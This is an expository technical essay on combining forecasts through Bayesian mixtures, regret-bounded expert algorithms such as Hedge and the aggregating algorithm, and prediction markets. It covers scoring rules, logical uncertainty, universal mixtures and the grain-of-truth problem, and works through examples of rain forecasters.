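# Market aggregation and Bayesian mixtures as models of bounded AI reasoning

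## Background: predictions, losses and limited computation

Market aggregation and Bayesian mixtures are two ways of combining many forecasts into one. A reasoner takes the probabilities that a set of predictors assign to an event and computes a single probability from them. Machine learning researchers call each predictor an expert, whether or not it predicts well. An expert can be a person, a weather model or a ten-line program.

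The running example has three forecasters who state the probability of rain for the next day every evening. One always says 0.2, another 0.5, and the third 0.8. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella wants one number, and the plain average is 0.5. After a week of rain, though, few people would still give the 0.2 forecaster an equal say, which raises the question of what rule should reduce that forecaster's influence.

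There are three main ways to combine experts' predictions. A Bayesian mixture takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the experts that gave higher probability to what happened. An expert algorithm with a regret bound sets the weights by a formula that provably keeps the total error close to that of the best expert. A betting market gives each trader money to bet and uses the price at which purchases and sales balance as the combined probability.

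Limited computing power is one reason to combine experts. In the textbook picture of rational belief, a reasoner holds a probability for every possible state of the world and revises all of them whenever evidence arrives. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, counts the assumption of unbounded computation as a serious drawback of this picture. After each observation, the reasoner must add up a term for every state to rescale the results into probabilities. With thirty yes-or-no facts, this sum has more than a billion terms, while combining three experts requires a sum of only three. The combined forecast can draw only on what the experts supply, but a reasoner that cannot tell beforehand which of several computationally light predictors is good can keep them all and judge them by their results.

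### Scoring a forecast

One wet day does not show that a forecast of a 0.8 probability of rain was right or that a forecast of 0.2 was wrong, so forecasters need a score that adds up over many days. A loss is a score in which lower is better. If p is the stated probability of rain, and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, then squared loss is (p − y)². Log loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln p on a wet day and −ln(1 − p) on a dry one.

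| Forecast of rain | Log loss if wet | Log loss if dry | Squared loss if wet | Squared loss if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces squared loss to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but announces p. The expected squared loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster minimizes expected loss by announcing q. Losses that are minimized in expectation only by reporting one's true belief are called strictly proper. Log loss is also strictly proper. A forecaster who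 believes 0.8 expects to lose 0.50 nats by saying 0.8 and 0.64 by saying 0.95. The absolute difference |p − y|, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, looks reasonable but is not proper, because the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.32 by saying 0.8 and only 0.20 by saying 1.

All proper losses rank the true probabilities first, but they can rank other forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data does not always remove the disagreement. Suppose it rains on each of four days. A cautious forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, while a bold one gives it 0.99 on three of the days and 0.01 on the fourth. The bold forecaster has a slightly lower total squared loss, 0.98 against 1.00. The cautious forecaster has a much lower total log loss, 2.77 against 4.64, because log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches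 zero. Anyone who combines experts therefore has to choose a loss first, and that choice determines how heavily a single confident mistake counts.

Both losses are routinely used with AI systems. Prophet Arena, a platform for testing language models as forecasters, grades them by squared loss. In a worked comparison in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), one forecaster has an expected score of 0.24 and another 0.40, where lower is better. Developers minimize log loss when they first train a language model. As Levine explains, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that actually followed.

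The sum of a forecaster's daily log losses equals the negative logarithm of the product of its daily probabilities. That product is the probability it gave to the whole run of weather. Over seven wet days and three dry ones, the 0.8 forecaster gave the observed sequence a probability of 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, or about 0.0017, so its total loss is 6.39 nats.

### Regret

A total loss of 6.39 nats is hard to interpret by itself, because some weather is harder to predict than other weather. Regret corrects for this difficulty by subtracting the total loss of the best expert in hindsight from the aggregate's total loss. In those ten days the 0.8 forecaster did best, with a loss of 6.39 nats, while the 0.5 forecaster lost 6.93 and the 0.2 forecaster 11.94. A reasoner that always predicted the plain average, 0.5, would have a regret of 6.93 − 6.39 = 0.54 nats. Measured by squared loss, its regret would be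 2.50 − 2.20 = 0.30.

The idea is useful mainly because it requires no assumptions about where the data come from. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. No player can guarantee a small total loss against an adversary who is free to choose any number, but a player who guesses the average of all the numbers so far is guaranteed a small regret against the best single guess in hindsight. After T rounds the regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if the adversary sees each guess before choosing. For a thousand rounds that is less than 32, or about 0.03 per round, and the bound per round keeps shrinking as T grows. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) describes the corresponding game with experts, in which a learner receives a prediction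 from each of N experts and makes its own, and then the learner and the experts each incur a loss for their errors. The environment in this game may also be adversarial.

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced regret in 1951, though by Orabona's account he preferred to call it "loss" and disliked the word "regret" as "charged with emotion". The word can also mislead, because an aggregate can have small regret and still forecast badly. Regret only compares the aggregate with the best of the forecasters it combines. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, the best of the three forecasters is the one who says 0.5. An aggregate that matches that forecaster has no regret, although anyone who noticed the pattern would predict every day correctly.

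### Prices as probabilities

Markets also produce probabilities, through prices. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise is worth 80 cents on average to someone who gives rain a probability of 0.8. Buying it at 60 cents brings an expected gain of 20 cents, and selling it at 90 cents brings an expected gain of 10 cents. This person is indifferent between buying and selling only at 80 cents, so that price can represent their belief, at least when the stakes are small enough that each extra dollar matters as much as the last.

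When several traders hold different beliefs, the price settles where purchases match sales, somewhere between the lowest belief and the highest. At 60 cents, for example, the 0.8 forecaster buys, while the 0.5 and 0.2 forecasters sell and expect to gain 10 and 40 cents a ticket. The exact price depends on how much each trader stakes. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that little theory supported interpreting such prices as probabilities. In response, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* gives conditions under which the price corresponds to the traders' mean belief, and finds that in a broad class of models it is usually close to that mean. How close depends largely on how averse the traders are to risk and how widely their beliefs spread.

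Betting also supplies an old argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone values the rain ticket at 80 cents and a ticket on no rain at 30. A bookmaker sells them both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If the two prices had added up to 90 cents, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets and made the same profit. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book, and beliefs that permit one are incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the reasoning goes back to Frank Ramsey and rests on a theorem that whenever betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that prices that obey the axioms are safe if the bets are suitably restricted, for instance to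 a finite number. Critics reply that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, although a market that must quote a price to everyone cannot. They add that a generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and hand over a sure gain. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the argument's other founder, had a better reason to worry about incoherence than the lost money, because they regarded it as a kind of inconsistency.

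### Uncertainty about unfinished computation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire, and an observer who knows exactly which program it runs. She may be unsure of the output because the input was determined by a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove. She may also be unsure because she has not had time to work out what the program does, which is perhaps to compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, which she could remove by reasoning alone.

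A sensible person who has not computed that digit would give each of its ten possible values a probability of 0.1, but coherence forbids this. A coherent probability function must give a statement at least as high a probability as any statement that implies it. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "the digit is 7" follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The same goes for every other logical consequence, however remote, and philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

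The Dutch book argument leads to the same conclusion. Someone who prices the ticket on 7 at 10 cents will sell it for 10 cents and pay out $1, a certain loss of 90 cents. But the bookmaker must know the digit to pick the right ticket, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection: the bookmaker's profit may depend on a complicated logical truth that nobody involved knows. A person who must quote odds on an unresolved arithmetic claim is sure to be exploitable at any price strictly between 0 and 1, even though such a price may be the one that fits her evidence. She could avoid this by guessing 0 or 1 and being lucky.

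Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a paper first published in 1967, discusses Savage's example of a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Some philosophers are wary of reading too much into such cases. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, points out that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe people miscounting their change or blundering at chess, but nobody directly observes a person having a middling credence in a necessary truth. That is a fair point, but it matters less for a forecasting program, whose probabilities can be read directly.

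*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives an example from the design of such programs, the statement that the exact probability of some event, given the predictor's data, lies between two specified bounds. The data already determine whether this statement is true, and enough computation would reveal the answer. In practice the predictor gives the statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1, only because it lacks the computing power to work out the answer.

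No computer, however large, can achieve omniscience. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computable function can assign probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic so that every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up. If a program could compute such probabilities to any accuracy, it could go through all the sentences in order and keep either the sentence or its negation each time, making sure that everything kept so far has a joint probability above zero. At least one of the two choices always qualifies, and the program can find it in finite time. This procedure would settle every question of arithmetic without contradicting any theorem, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

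Under these axioms, Mercier and colleagues can offer at best a function that a program approaches in the limit. The program's successive guesses converge on the right probability, but no one can ever tell how far off the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues regard this as useless for finite reasoners.

Any program that assigns probabilities to all of arithmetic is therefore incoherent, and someone with enough knowledge could bet against it at a sure profit. Hacking and others have proposed that a reasoner need not respect an implication until someone has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that this does not settle what the probability should be until then. Their proposal, the logical inductor, keeps the opponent who bets against the reasoner but limits that opponent's computing power.

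## Bayesian mixtures of complete predictors

A Bayesian mixture treats its experts as rival hypotheses about the process that produces the data. Every expert must be complete, meaning that it gives a probability in every round, whatever has happened before. The reasoner assigns each expert a positive prior weight that expresses initial trust, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, the reasoner announces the weighted average of the experts' probabilities and then observes the outcome. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome, then dividing all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

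If the three rain forecasters start with equal weights of 1/3, the first forecast is 0.5. If it rains, the reasoner multiplies the weights by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then rescales them to 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. The next forecast is (2 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.8)/15 = 0.62. A dry day would have reversed the weights and lowered the forecast to 0.38. The weights change as follows over a week of daily rain.

| Wet days so far | Weight of 0.2 forecaster | Weight of 0.5 forecaster | Weight of 0.8 forecaster | Next forecast |
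|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.269 | 0.688 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.964 | 0.79 |

The 0.2 forecaster's weight is close to zero by the end of the week, but it never reaches zero, so a long drought could restore it. Statisticians call this procedure Bayesian model averaging when the forecasters are statistical models. The same numbers describe a betting market in which each forecaster's weight is its share of the money.

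### A bound that holds for any data

The mixture gave two wet days in a row a probability of 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31. The three experts gave them 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, and the average of these is also 0.31. The match is no accident. Each day's forecast equals the prior-weighted average of the probabilities the experts gave to the whole record including that day, divided by the same average for the record up to the day before. When the daily forecasts are multiplied together, everything cancels except the last average. So if x is the whole record, Pᵢ(x) the probability expert i gave it, and wᵢ that expert's prior weight, the mixture's probability for the record is

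Q(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x).

No term in this sum is negative, so Q(x) is at least as large as any one of them, wᵢPᵢ(x). Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) + ln(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is expert i's. The mixture's loss therefore never exceeds expert i's by more than ln(1/wᵢ) nats, however long the record grows. For three equally weighted forecasters, this bound is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

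The proof uses only arithmetic. It does not assume that days are independent, that the climate is stable, or that any forecaster is accurate. Even an adversary who saw each forecast before choosing the weather could not raise the regret above 1.10 nats.

Updating may not help the mixture over a short run. In the ten days with seven wet and three dry, its regret is 0.64 nats, slightly more than the 0.54 from always predicting 0.5. After a hundred days in the same proportions, its regret is only 1.09 nats, compared with 5.4 from always predicting 0.5. Long lists of experts also add little to the loss, since a million equally weighted experts raise the limit on regret to just 13.8 nats, although running them all still takes computation.

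### When one of the experts is right

The bound compares the mixture with its experts, not with the true probabilities. A stronger guarantee holds in the realizable case, where one of the experts assigns the true probabilities. Suppose first that this expert always assigns 0 or 1 and is never wrong, and that the reasoner always guesses the outcome to which the mixture assigns the higher probability. Each wrong guess means that the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so the correct expert's weight at least doubles. A weight that starts at 1/1,000 can double only nine times before it would exceed 1, so the reasoner makes at most nine mistakes in total.

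When outcomes are random, even someone who knows the true probabilities makes mistakes, so the useful measure is how many more the mixture makes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that if the true probability always differs from one half by at least ε, the expected number of extra mistakes over all time is at most ln(1/w)/ε, where w is the true expert's prior weight. If the chance of rain is 0.8 every day, the mixture of three forecasters will make fewer than four extra mistakes in expectation.

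A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins also covers beliefs about the distant future. If a reasoner gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, then, with probability 1, its beliefs about all future events converge to the true probabilities. Mathematicians say that such beliefs merge with the truth. A mixture that includes the true expert always meets the theorem's condition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies the theorem to the old puzzle of whether all ravens are black. If they are, and the mixture includes the true process, the probability it gives to this claim approaches 1, even though the claim covers infinitely many ravens and only finitely many have been observed.

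*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the theorem's condition is essentially necessary for merging. If the chance of rain is 0.7, for instance, 70% of days will certainly be wet in the long run, but the mixture of three forecasters gives this event a probability of zero and will still do so after any amount of data. No single predictor can merge in this full sense with every fixed chance of rain between 0 and 1, but Laplace's rule, which forecasts (wet days + 1)/(all days + 2), does converge to the right forecasts for the next few days.

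*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) raises a more philosophical limitation. On a Bayesian reading, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem shows only that a Bayesian is sure another forecaster's predictions will converge with her own. If her prior excludes the truth, her confidence is no evidence that they will. The ln(1/w) bound does not have this limitation, because it holds for each individual record.

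### When no expert is right

A set of hypotheses is misspecified when it does not include the process that produced the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what happens in this case. Under suitable conditions, the posterior weights concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is the expected extra log loss from using a hypothesis in place of the true probabilities. More data usually remove the effect of badly chosen prior weights, but they do not generally fix misspecification.

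If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the 0.8 forecaster has an average log loss of 0.639 nats a day and the 0.5 forecaster 0.693, so the mixture's forecast converges to 0.8. A fixed blend with one third of the weight on 0.5 and two thirds on 0.8 would forecast exactly 0.7. Bayes' rule doesn't find this blend because it updates the weights as if exactly one expert were correct. It also can't add a pattern that every expert misses.

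The hypothesis closest in relative entropy may be a poor choice for other purposes. Jewson explains that log loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that removing one outlying observation, or slightly changing the probabilities a model gives to extreme values, can lead to very different conclusions. The model's stated margins of error also contain the quantity being estimated less often than they should.

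A Bayesian mixture can put nearly all its weight on one expert even when the experts are equally good. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in the first version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, which give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. In a hundred tosses, a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 happens more than a third of the time, and the odds in favour of one hypothesis are then at least a million to one. They report a conjecture that the same effect explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

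Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), the published version of the same paper, tested a more ordinary problem, predicting a number Y from a set of input variables. The hypotheses were linear models numbered 0 to 50, where model p predicts Y from a weighted sum of the first p inputs and assumes that the random noise around this prediction has the same variance everywhere. The true Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. In one condition the noise had a variance of 1/40 throughout, so model 4 was correct. In the other, a fair coin was tossed for each data point. If it landed heads, the inputs and Y were all zero, and if it landed tails, the noise had a variance of 1/20. This made only the assumption of constant variance false. The average variance was still 1/40, and model 4 with the right coefficients was still the best in the set by both log loss and squared error.

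The results are averages over 30 runs. When a model was correct, Bayesian averaging did very well, and raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. When the noise assumption was false, the weights moved to models with far too many inputs. For the first hundred or so data points, the mixture's squared error averaged about three times that of the best model, and the mixture also underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but needed more data with a maximum of 100 inputs than with 50.

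The mixture met its log loss guarantee throughout, and in one run that Grünwald and van Ommen examined closely, it even had a lower total log loss than the best single model until about the hundredth data point. If the data had come from one of the models, drawn according to the prior weights, a lead as large as the one it had at 90 points would have had a probability below one in ten trillion. They trace the lead to the points where the inputs were zero. A mixture of models need not have constant noise, and this one's predictions had very little spread at those points, so it gained more there than it lost through its bad predictions elsewhere. For any single model in the set, low log loss implies low squared error, but this does not hold for a mixture. The problem cannot arise if every mixture of the hypotheses is itself one of the hypotheses.

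They call their test "evilly chosen" and do not prove that the mixture would fail forever with infinitely many inputs. The effect shrank but did not disappear when they let the points at zero vary slightly. Updating more slowly, with a learning rate below 1, largely repaired the predictions, although they note in the supplementary material that this does not fix some misspecification problems.

Weights also collapse onto one model when a language model writes the hypotheses. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate candidate statistical programs to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, with 250 programs for each hazard. With data from only 20 counties for each hazard, Bayesian averaging gave one program a weight of 1.000 for hurricanes, 1.000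 for inland floods and 0.998 for wildfires.

They compared this with stacking, which leaves out each data point in turn and chooses the fixed blend that best predicts the points left out. In the rain example, stacking could find the blend that predicts 0.7. Here it divided nearly all the weight between two programs in each task, and for hurricanes it gave the most weight, 0.759, to a different program from the one Bayesian averaging had favoured. Yet the two methods had almost the same log scores (higher is better) on ten further counties. Averaging scored −5.983 and stacking −5.999 on hurricanes, their scores on floods were identical, and on wildfires they scored −177.922 and −177.897 respectively. Ten counties are a weak test, but the results still show that a program with a weight of 1.000 was not necessarily the only one that could predict well.

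### A mixture over every computable predictor

One way to avoid misspecification is to include every computable predictor in the mixture. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a mixture, now called the universal mixture. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) defines it by listing every predictor whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, giving each a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and taking the weighted sum. Approximating from below means producing underestimates that rise towards the right value. The list includes defective predictors whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing an answer. The usual weights favour simplicity, giving a predictor with a program k bits long a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ.

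The universal mixture has dominance over every predictor on the list, meaning that it gives each sequence at least c times the probability the predictor gives it, where c is a positive constant for that predictor. This is the earlier inequality Q(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x) with infinitely many experts, and c is the predictor's weight wᵢ. The total log loss of a predictor with a 1,000-bit program and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can therefore be at most about 693 nats lower than the mixture's, however much data arrive.

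Solomonoff proved that if the data follow any computable probability law (the realizable setting), the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) constructs exceptions, which are individual sequences that pass every computable test of randomness but on which some universal mixtures fail to converge. Such exceptions have a total probability of zero. A more practical worry is that the mixture also includes hostile programs, which predict well for years in order to mislead later.

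No program can compute the universal mixture. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next symbol whichever of 0 and 1 the predictor considers less likely, or 0 in a tie. The predictor loses at least ln 2 nats at every step. But the sequence is itself computable, so some program on the list predicts it with no loss, and the predictor's regret against that program grows without limit. The universal mixture's regret against each program on its list is bounded, so the mixture cannot be a computable predictor.

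A wider class of predictors can contain a member that dominates the class. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* states that the universal mixture is itself approximable from below, so it belongs to the class over which it mixes. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* compares seven classes with one another and reduces the 49 combinations to four basic cases, two of which allow dominance. Approximation from below is little help to someone who needs a forecast today, because a forecast is the ratio of the probabilities of two sequences. While the estimates of both probabilities are still rising by unknown amounts, nobody can tell whether the current forecast is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues found the same difficulty with arithmetic.

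### Reasoners that are part of what they predict

A mixture of the three rain forecasters is not one of the three, because its forecast changes with experience while theirs are fixed. Suppose Ann forecasts rain with this mixture, and Bob tries to predict Ann's forecasts using only the same three experts. Bob's hypotheses are misspecified, even though he reasons exactly as Ann does. The problem is general, because running a mixture normally takes more computation than running any one of its experts. A reasoner is usually simpler than its environment when that environment includes the reasoner itself or equally capable reasoners.

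Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem, after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, that is, gives positive probability to what the others actually do. But a Bayesian player plays a best response to its beliefs, so the set of strategies it considers must contain the best responses to beliefs about the same set. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that only small sets are known to have this property, apart from their own construction and its predecessors, and that several impossibility theorems are obstacles to finding larger ones.

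One of the small sets comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players always gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round or until either player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, some strategy in the set is a best response. With richer sets, the natural plan is to run the opponent's program and respond to its output. If both players do this, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

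*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) broke this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above or below one half and then do the opposite, so either fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. The program then prints 0 and 1 equally often, which makes the random answer consistent. The strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle include Bayes-optimal strategies for beliefs over those same strategies.

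Wyeth and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, judge that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a known repeated game, their Bayesian players come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In an unknown game, their proof requires players who occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and act as if it were true. A program can approach all of these strategies in the limit, but it cannot compute how close it has come.

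*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the mixture to the reasoner itself. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with everything it will observe. Its actions are then evidence about similar agents, such as copies of the same AI model. A universe containing similar agents has a shorter description than one containing unrelated agents, so a simplicity prior gives it more weight.

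The effect on behaviour is clearest when two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma once. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's. An agent of the new kind expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, their play approaches an equilibrium in which each agent responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. These beliefs may be wrong about what would happen after actions that no agent takes. For a prior that covers all computable universes, the grain of truth again comes from a reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues present the resulting agents as an ideal against which to measure real ones.

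## Expert algorithms that bound regret

The ln(1/w) bound on a Bayesian mixture's regret holds for any data, but only under log loss. It does not directly apply to many decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella each morning when every wrong choice loses one point. Computer scientists have designed algorithms that limit regret for other losses too. The best known, Hedge, works for any loss between 0 and 1.

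### Hedge

Suppose ten weather services each recommend taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. Hedge gives every service a weight and follows one of them, picked at random with probabilities equal to the weights. Its expected loss for the day is therefore the weighted average of the services' losses. The weight of service i is proportional to

πᵢ exp(−ηLᵢ),

where πᵢ is its prior weight, Lᵢ is its total loss so far, and η is the learning rate, a positive number that sets how sharply a weight falls with losses. With η = 0.136, each wrong recommendation multiplies a service's weight by about 0.87, before rescaling. The formula gives the algorithm its other name, exponential weights.

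A short argument bounds the regret. Let wᵢ be an expert's current weight and ℓᵢ its loss in the current round, and define the mix loss of the round as

m = −(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ),

where Σ stands for a sum over all experts. This is a kind of average that leans towards the smaller losses. When we add up the mix losses of all rounds, everything cancels except −(1/η) ln Σ πᵢ exp(−ηLᵢ), just as the daily forecasts of the Bayesian mixture cancelled. Keeping only expert i's term, as before, shows that the total mix loss is at most Lᵢ + (1/η) ln(1/πᵢ).

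Hedge's expected loss is the ordinary weighted average, which is never smaller than the mix loss. For losses between 0 and 1, an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits the difference to η/8 per round. After T rounds with N equally weighted experts, then,

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A low learning rate makes the first term large because bad experts keep their weight for too long, and a high one makes the second term large because the weights react too strongly to luck. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2), a result that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. For ten services and 1,000 mornings, η is 0.136 and the bound is 33.9, or about 0.034 per morning. A simpler derivation in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025)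 has η/2 in place of η/8 and gives a bound twice as large. Both bounds hold for any weather, even if an adversary chooses each day's losses after seeing the weights, as long as it cannot foresee the random pick.

No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. Suppose that one service always says to take the umbrella, another always says to leave it, and a fair coin decides whether it rains. Every strategy makes 500 mistakes in 1,000 mornings on average. But the coin rarely splits evenly, and the luckier service makes only about 487 mistakes on average, so every strategy has an expected regret of about 12.6. Hedge's bound for two experts is 18.6, and both numbers grow as √T. On easier data, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), simply following the expert with the fewest mistakes so far can keep regret constant, but this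 strategy has no guarantee against an adversary. The same paper gives a version of Hedge that doesn't require knowing T in advance. Its learning rate in round t is 2√(ln N / t), and its regret is at most √(T ln N) for every T, which is about 48 for ten services over 1,000 mornings.

It is harder to work out how far Hedge falls short of perfect play, and mathematicians have done so exactly only for up to five experts. In this version of the game, an adversary controls the experts' gains and play stops at a random time. With up to four experts, the adversary's best strategy is to rank them by their records, split them into odd and even ranks, and toss a coin to decide which group gains. With five, it puts the first and third in one group and the rest in the other. Calder and Drenska (2026) prove in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that with six or more experts,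 no fixed split by rank is always optimal. By their formulas, the smallest regret that any player can guarantee in a long game is 32% below the bound for exponential weights when there are five experts, and 11% below it when there are very many.

The restriction to losses between 0 and 1 matters more. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) studies losses that have no upper limit and are occasionally very large. If the losses have a finite average square, an algorithm can still keep regret growth to √T. If only a lower power of the losses, 1 + ε, has a finite average, the best possible rate is T^(1/(1 + ε)), or T^(2/3) when ε = 0.5.

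### Bayes' rule as a special case

Under log loss, exp(−Lᵢ) is the probability that expert i assigned to the whole record. So with η = 1, Hedge weights each expert in proportion to its prior weight times that probability, which is Bayes' rule.

However, Hedge would use the weights to pick one forecaster and announce that forecaster's probability, while the mixture announces the weighted average. The log loss of the average is −ln Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to the outcome. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, note that this equals the mix loss at η = 1. The extra η/8 per round therefore disappears, leaving a regret of at most ln N however long the game lasts.

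For ten experts, the log-loss regret bound of ln N is 2.3 nats, while Hedge's bound over 1,000 rounds is 33.9. The two bounds are on different scales because Hedge's loss per round is at most 1 and log loss has no upper limit. Their growth rates can still be compared, and only Hedge's bound grows with the number of rounds. Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid, in *Interpreting prediction markets*, cite a proof that a common type of automated market maker is equivalent to a regret-minimizing algorithm.

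### Squared loss and the aggregating algorithm

Some losses other than log loss also allow constant regret. Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm uses the same exponential weights but combines the forecasts differently. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) describes it step by step. In each round, the algorithm looks for a single forecast whose loss will be no greater than the mix loss, whatever the outcome. If such a forecast exists for every set of expert forecasts and every set of weights, the loss is η-mixable and the regret is at most (ln N)/η. Vovk also proved the converse, that constant regret is achievable only for mixable losses.

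Squared loss, (p − y)², is mixable for learning rates η up to 2. Suppose the three rain forecasters start with equal prior weights and η = 2. After one wet day, their squared losses are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, and their weights become 0.154, 0.336 and 0.511. The mix loss for the second day will be 0.166 if it rains and 0.359 if it stays dry. The algorithm's forecast p must not have a higher loss than the mix loss in either case, so it needs (1 − p)² ≤ 0.166 and p² ≤ 0.359, which puts p between 0.593 and 0.599. The algorithm subtracts the rainy-day mix loss from the dry-day one, halves the difference and adds 0.5, which gives 0.597. The weighted average of the forecasts, 0.607, is too high because its loss on a dry day would be 0.369, above the limit of 0.359.

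Mourtada and Maillard show that the plain weighted average of forecasts still always meets the limit under squared loss if the learning rate is lowered to 1/2, but this makes the bound four times as large. Hedge can also handle squared loss by following one expert at random, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. The first three rows of this table are therefore on the same scale.

| Method, with ten experts and 1,000 rounds | Loss | Learning rate | Bound on regret |
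|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, following one expert at random | Squared | 0.136 | 33.9 |
| Weighted average of forecasts | Squared | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Aggregating algorithm | Squared | 2 | 1.15 |
| Bayesian mixture | Log | 1 | 2.3 nats |

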